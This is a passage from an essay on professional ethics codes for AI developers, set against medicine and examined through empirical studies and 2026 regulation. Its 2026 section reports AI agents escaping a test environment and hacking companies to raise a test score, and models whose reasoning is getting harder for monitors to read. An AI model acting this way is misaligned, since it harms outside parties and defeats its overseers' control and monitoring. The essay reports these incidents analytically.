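Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes a more systematic comparison with medicine. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or similar statements for AI, and reviewers had found that many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher who cites Boddington's book, thinks the resemblance is misleading because AI lacks four things that help these principles to work in medicine:

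- **Common aims.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and private companies and their employees owe their main duties to shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared account.
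- **Proven methods.** Doctors rarely reason from high-level principles at the bedside. They follow hospital policies and precedents that others have tested and revised over time. AI has no comparable way of turning "fairness" into a design requirement, and people who agree on the word may want quite different systems.
- **Accountability.** Patients can sue, and medical boards can end a career. Computing societies have no comparable sanction.

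Mittelstadt anticipates the reply that hospitals have to balance their books too. He says strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit, whereas the rules on AI were patchy. That was a fair description of the situation in 2019, but it means some of the gap between medicine and AI comes from the law, so legislators could narrow it.

He agrees with Boddington that AI has open membership, weak sanctions and opaque systems, and adds that developers may never see the people their decisions harm. But he puts more weight on conflicting interests. Even if developers understood their models perfectly, an insurer and its customers would still want different things from a system that sets premiums.

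His remedies also go further than hers. He suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, which would let a professional body strike people off. He also wants AI ethics to pay more attention to organisations, because a professional code tends to put the blame on unethical individuals rather than harmful business models. Licensing would fix the membership problem for the systems it covered, but it would not resolve Boddington's concern about control, because a licensed developer could still build a model that nobody understands.

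The political philosopher Rob Reich reaches a similar conclusion from the history of science. In Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), he compares AI science to a "late-stage teenager" that has just discovered its powers. He contrasts it with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, had a nightmare about Hitler getting hold of it and helped bring researchers together. By Reich's account, they adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a scientist edited embryos anyway, conferences disinvited him, journals wouldn't publish him, and a Chinese court eventually sent him to prison. Reich thinks that someone who built a model to predict criminality from faces would face no professional consequences.

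The CRISPR case suggests that a profession can punish its members without a formal register, since the scientist's colleagues shut him out. But exclusion may matter less to a developer with a well-paid company job, who may not need journals and conferences as scientists do. The norm against the experiment also failed to prevent it.

Reich doesn't think AI can adopt medicine's norms unchanged. He wants prominent AI scientists to speak up for professional norms, and outside auditors and review boards to check the work. One model is a pilot scheme at Stanford, where researchers applying for certain grants must first pass a review by a panel that includes anthropologists, historians and doctors. Like Boddington, he wants the field to involve outsiders before a scandal forces it to, although he relies more on formal reviewers and she on broad public discussion.

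### How the assumptions look in 2026

Boddington made these arguments in 2016 and 2017, and the comparisons with later events that follow are not hers.

Developers still can't fully explain their models. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals by December 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

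These teams have made progress. Anthropic now bases monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. But models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. So Boddington's claim that some decisions might be unexplainable in principle remains unproven, but her practical worry has held up well.

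The case for a code that covers machine behaviour is stronger than it was in 2017. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused its training. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" (October 2026). That month, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its own models, which is listed on the company's *Alignment* page.

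No employee decided to attack those companies, and the agents weren't a product that had failed a customer. A code limited to these two subjects would have covered the break-in only indirectly, through the duty to test dangerous systems safely. That duty still matters because a professional body can discipline a person but not a model. The published cases also weaken an excuse that Boddington's argument might otherwise give developers, that nobody expected an agent to break out of its test. A developer could honestly say that in 2017, but OpenAI has since described it happening, so other developers should plan for it.

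Companies have begun to write codes for the machines themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including whose instructions to follow when instructions conflict. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. These documents are close to the third layer Boddington asked for, but each company writes its own. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's constitution. Anthropic gained a philosopher's advice, but as an employee's, and Boddington wanted people with serious interests outside AI. The Model Spec was already in place when OpenAI's agents broke out, so written rules for models don't remove the need for people with a duty to check them.

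Outsiders have gained some access to the laboratories. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it had made agreements with four groups, including METR. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

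This is an improvement on 2017, and concentration helped make it possible, because a few evaluators can cover much of the most advanced work. They can tell the public whether a company is keeping its promises. But they are specialists who work on terms agreed with the company, and they don't give the public a say in what the promises should be.

Developers have also acted together without a professional body. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The total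 soon passed 1,200 and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to such work (statement reproduced by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The letter shows that people at rival companies can agree on something specific, which Boddington expected to be difficult in such a loosely organised field. But its main request is to a government, while a code puts duties on the people who adopt it. The signatories' standing also came from their jobs, so they would lose it if they resigned or were fired.

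Another letter from 2026 comes closer to the contract between professionals that Davis describes. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand of their employees declared "We Will Not Be Divided" in a letter urging their employers to resist the pressure. Like Davis, they saw that one refusal achieves little. But no professional body could hold the signatories to their position or protect them if their employers disagreed.

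## How codes fail, and whether they change what people do

Boddington (2017) writes in *Codes of Professional Ethics*, a chapter of her book on AI, that a code of ethics is "only as good as the institution behind it". Her most extreme example is the guidelines on medical experiments that Germany's Reich Minister of the Interior issued in 1931. They were remarkably advanced, distinguishing treatment from research, requiring written records of informed consent, making clear who was responsible and banning experiments on the dying. Little more than a decade later, doctors who knew about the guidelines were carrying out the experiments that led to the Nuremberg trials.

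The University of Oxford page for her project gives another example, the American energy company Enron, which had an inspiring code of ethics. Its rules on conflicts of interest should have stopped the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, from running partnerships that did business with Enron, but the board waived those rules. The partnerships helped hide Enron's losses until the company collapsed in 2001.

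The two codes failed for different reasons. In Germany a dictatorship had taken over the institutions, so better wording would hardly have helped. Enron's directors could have applied their code and chose not to. Boddington's claim may be hard to disprove, since anyone can blame a failed code on the institution afterwards. Testing it means comparing codes that organisations enforce with codes that they have but don't enforce.

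### Harms and remedies

Boddington also thinks codes can make things worse. She describes the harms in one chapter and suggests remedies in another, and most of the harms and remedies match fairly well.

People may do exactly what a code requires and nothing more. Medical researchers have looked for a lenient ethics board, or moved their work to countries with weaker standards. Hospital staff can come to see informed consent as a chore, "consenting the patient", that ends when the patient signs. Boddington suggests writing codes at several levels of detail. A hospital could keep its rule about signatures but place it under a broader principle that patients must understand the risks, so that a confused patient's signature wouldn't count. Somebody would still have to check whether patients understood, which takes longer than checking a form.

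A code can also encourage people to leave ethics to someone else. Boddington is wary of posts such as "Chief Values Officer" for this reason. But she also sees good reasons to make named people responsible for particular issues, because on a large project everyone may assume someone else is dealing with a problem. The two views are compatible if the named person's job is narrow. For example, one person might decide whether test results are good enough to release a product, while the engineers who ran the tests must still report bad ones.

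An impressive code may calm the public without changing anything else. Boddington expects AI organisations to be especially tempted to use codes this way because so many people fear the technology. She wants them to be open about who sits on their ethics boards, how they recruit members and how the boards operate, and to admit what they can't yet control. These disclosures give outsiders something to check, but a company could make them all and still ignore its board.

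Limits can also erode gradually. Boddington recalls that 30 years earlier, the consensus in Britain was that nobody would even consider letting parents choose an embryo's sex for social reasons. People later did consider it, though Britain still bans the practice. She accepts that a change like this can be a sensible response to experience. To help people tell sensible changes from erosion, she suggests making someone responsible for remembering what the organisation decided and why, and inviting sceptics to challenge new decisions. In a later example, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the promise from its principles in February 2025. Someone responsible for remembering past decisions could have asked whether the original reasons still held, but couldn't have stopped the change.

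Boddington has no solution to the last problem, which is that careful people may follow the rules while reckless people carry on without them. She mentions a children's book about a perfectly behaved girl who won't break the school's rule against running, even when a crocodile enters the playground. If responsible researchers avoid a dangerous area, they may also be unable to defend against people who don't. And she thinks sacrificing other people to your ideals is much worse than sacrificing yourself. In 2017 she could point to OpenAI's plan to publish its work as one response, but OpenAI has since kept its strongest models closed. The worry is real but also a convenient excuse, because a company that wants to skip a safety test can nearly always name a less careful rival.

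### Virtue instead of rules

Detailed rules go out of date, so some people would rather rely on developers' character. The Association of Internet Researchers recommends practical wisdom, which lets someone tell when a rule no longer fits.

Boddington doubts that virtue can replace rules when technology changes quickly, partly because practical wisdom is rare. In Aristotle's account, people also learn virtues from older people who already have them, but nobody had decades of experience with machine learning that a young developer could copy. People also have to agree on whom to copy, and Aristotle's society is a poor guide, since it kept slaves and excluded women from public life. Finally, his theory based the virtues on what is unique about human beings, which AI calls into question.

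For similar reasons, Boddington wouldn't use virtue to choose who writes a code. "Virtuous" could easily end up meaning agreeable, or similar to whoever is choosing. She would prefer a group of people with different experiences and ways of thinking.

This is a good argument against relying on virtue alone. But following rules takes judgement too, because an engineer first has to notice that a rule applies.

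### The psychology behind her warnings

Boddington takes many of her warnings from social psychology, and some of that research has held up poorly. In the best-known version of Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest shock, 450 volts. Boddington is most interested in the subjects who voiced moral doubts but carried on. On her reading, voicing doubts let them keep thinking of themselves as good people, which made it easier to continue. She worries that signing a declaration of ethical intent could have the same effect.

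But this was Milgram's interpretation of what he saw. He didn't assign some subjects to voice doubts and others to stay silent, so he couldn't measure what difference voicing doubts made. The sociologist Matthew Hollander later analysed recordings of the sessions and found that obedient subjects resisted too, but those who eventually refused tended to object earlier and more directly. This suggests that the kind of objection matters.

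The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archives that the experimenter often departed from the script to pressure people, and that many subjects suspected the shocks were fake. But Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found nearly as many people willing to go on as Milgram had. So the finding about obedience has held up better than the claim about voicing doubts.

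Boddington has better evidence in a 2010 study by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard. They asked people with managerial experience to award bonuses at a fictional company. When the company's stated values emphasised merit, participants gave men larger bonuses than equally rated women. The researchers did vary the stated values, but awarding imaginary bonuses is very different from working under a code of ethics.

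The Stanford Prison Experiment is much weaker support. Zimbardo randomly assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners, and many guards treated the prisoners harshly. He stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days, when Christina Maslach, who wasn't directly involved, protested. Boddington cites Zimbardo's work on how people feel less responsible in groups and why they behave worse on the night shift, and treats Maslach's protest as a sign that organisations need outsiders.

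In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier used the study's archives to argue that the organisers had coached the guards. In one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo rejected the criticism, but if Le Texier is right, the study can't show that ordinary people become cruel just because someone gives them a role. It might show what happens when the people in charge encourage cruelty. That would fit Boddington's emphasis on institutions, but the study is a single case with no control group.

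Boddington's advice to involve people who think differently rests partly on a 2004 paper in which Lu Hong and Scott Page simulated problem-solving with simple computer programs rather than studying people. The programs searched a ring of random numbers for the highest one, each with its own rule for how far ahead to look. On average, teams of randomly chosen programs found higher numbers than teams of the best individual programs, because the best ones had similar rules and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem with a similar conclusion.

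The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was trivial and had no implications for real groups. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues later found that teams of the best programs can win when the numbers are less random, because skill on one problem then carries over to similar ones. A more basic difficulty in applying the result to ethics is that every program was looking for the same highest number, while people who write a code disagree about what a good outcome would be. Boddington's other argument for wide participation, that it is fairer to the people affected, doesn't depend on the theorem.

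### Direct tests of codes

The most direct test with software developers is McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code since 1972. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting work as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company. The rest were told that the backbone was the ACM code, and were shown a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

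The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept cars' pollution within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 of 49 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of 56 who hadn't seen it.

This is discouraging for supporters of codes, but the study was small. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of those without it, and even that gap wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the study compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics.

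Vignettes also have limits that a bigger sample wouldn't fix. Participants say what they would do, but they have nothing to lose and face no deadline or angry boss. Reading a code once is different from working under it for years. A questionnaire that people answer alone also can't test Davis's argument that a code helps engineers refuse because they expect their colleagues to refuse too. And Boddington could say that she would have predicted the result, since the imaginary company didn't enforce the code.

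Well-known scandals might influence developers more than a code does. In McNamara and colleagues' study, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen story afterwards had agreed to write the software. The researchers suggest that such scandals could help developers see the consequences of their choices. But students who follow this sort of news may have been more cautious to begin with.

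There is much more research on companies' own codes, but at first sight it is inconclusive. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, found 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak benefit, 33% found no significant relationship, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that codes could be counterproductive. Researchers had defined codes and success in different ways, and 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions of their workplace. Someone who likes their employer may say both that the code works and that colleagues behave well.

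The evidence is clearer when researchers separate having a code from enforcing it. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined results from more than 30 years of research. They found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but less unethical behaviour where organisations enforced one. Several factors also predicted behaviour better than they predicted intentions, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on vignettes. According to a later study, *Good apples in good barrels*, the finding about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies.

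Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, reached a similar conclusion. Having a code explained very little of the unethical behaviour people observed. A model that also included the code's content, how the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers supported it explained 32%. In some conditions, codes backfired. These are correlations, and well-run companies may have fewer problems for other reasons. Still, they support Boddington's claim about institutions, which is a problem for AI because the field has no body able to enforce a code.

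Recent studies of practitioners suggest that lack of awareness isn't the main obstacle. Participants in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), a study on autonomous driving, knew something about AI ethics, but the researchers concluded that practitioners generally don't account for it in their work. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, points to commercial pressure. Of the 22 respondents who put market deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors first. These subgroups are very small, but people who put quality first reported significantly less interference. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) points out that there is still little data on how organisations interpret and apply ethical principles.

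In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026) examined 40,079 files of instructions that developers wrote for AI coding agents, from 8,893 software projects. They identified 30 categories of ethical considerations, written as concrete rules for the agent. This is the level of detail Boddington wanted for engineers. But the rules mostly concern developers and others involved in the projects, while public ethics frameworks are meant to protect users and society. Nobody has yet tested whether the agents follow these rules.

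### Codes and law

If codes work mainly when someone enforces them, it may seem better to legislate instead. Some critics go further and say that voluntary ethics delays legislation. Alpsancar's *What is AI Ethics?* (2023) reviews the charge that companies exploit the lack of hard rules and use their codes to avoid public scrutiny. She adds that industry codes leave basic questions open, including who has the authority to issue them and what happens to someone who ignores them.

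The history of EU policy provides some evidence for this charge. An expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that the group had planned to set "red lines", including one against social scoring of citizens, and then softened them under pressure from industry. But the EU's AI Act later banned social scoring, and its preamble refers to the same guidelines. So the voluntary guidelines may have delayed the law, but they didn't prevent it and may have helped to prepare it.

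Boddington wants codes and laws to complement each other, and Alpsancar accepts that codes can fill gaps where technology has outpaced legislation. Law may also make developers take ethics more seriously. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners in Europe are consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere and often cite EU regulation. But Australian practitioners were influenced by their government's voluntary principles, so not only binding law raises awareness.

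The EU and California now combine codes with law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's law addresses Boddington's worry that codes may be only for show, because the state can hold a company to what it has promised, but it could also tempt companies to promise less.

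Enforcement depends on someone inside the company speaking up. McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers at Volkswagen raised objections with management but didn't go to the authorities. Boddington wants codes to include procedures for whistleblowers, and communication good enough that people rarely need them. She cites evidence that whistleblowers often fear retaliation even where the law protects them.

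AI staff had particular reason to worry about speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and they risked losing their vested equity if they refused. That June, current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in a public letter that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks weren't yet regulated.

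EU law now protects workers, contractors and former employees who report breaches of the AI Act, and an employer that punishes them has to prove that it had another reason. These protections generally apply only to reports of a breach, whereas California's SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to silence the staff it protects, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. However, it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A California engineer outside those roles who discovers a lesser danger that breaks no law could therefore have a professional duty to report it but little legal protection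 for doing so.
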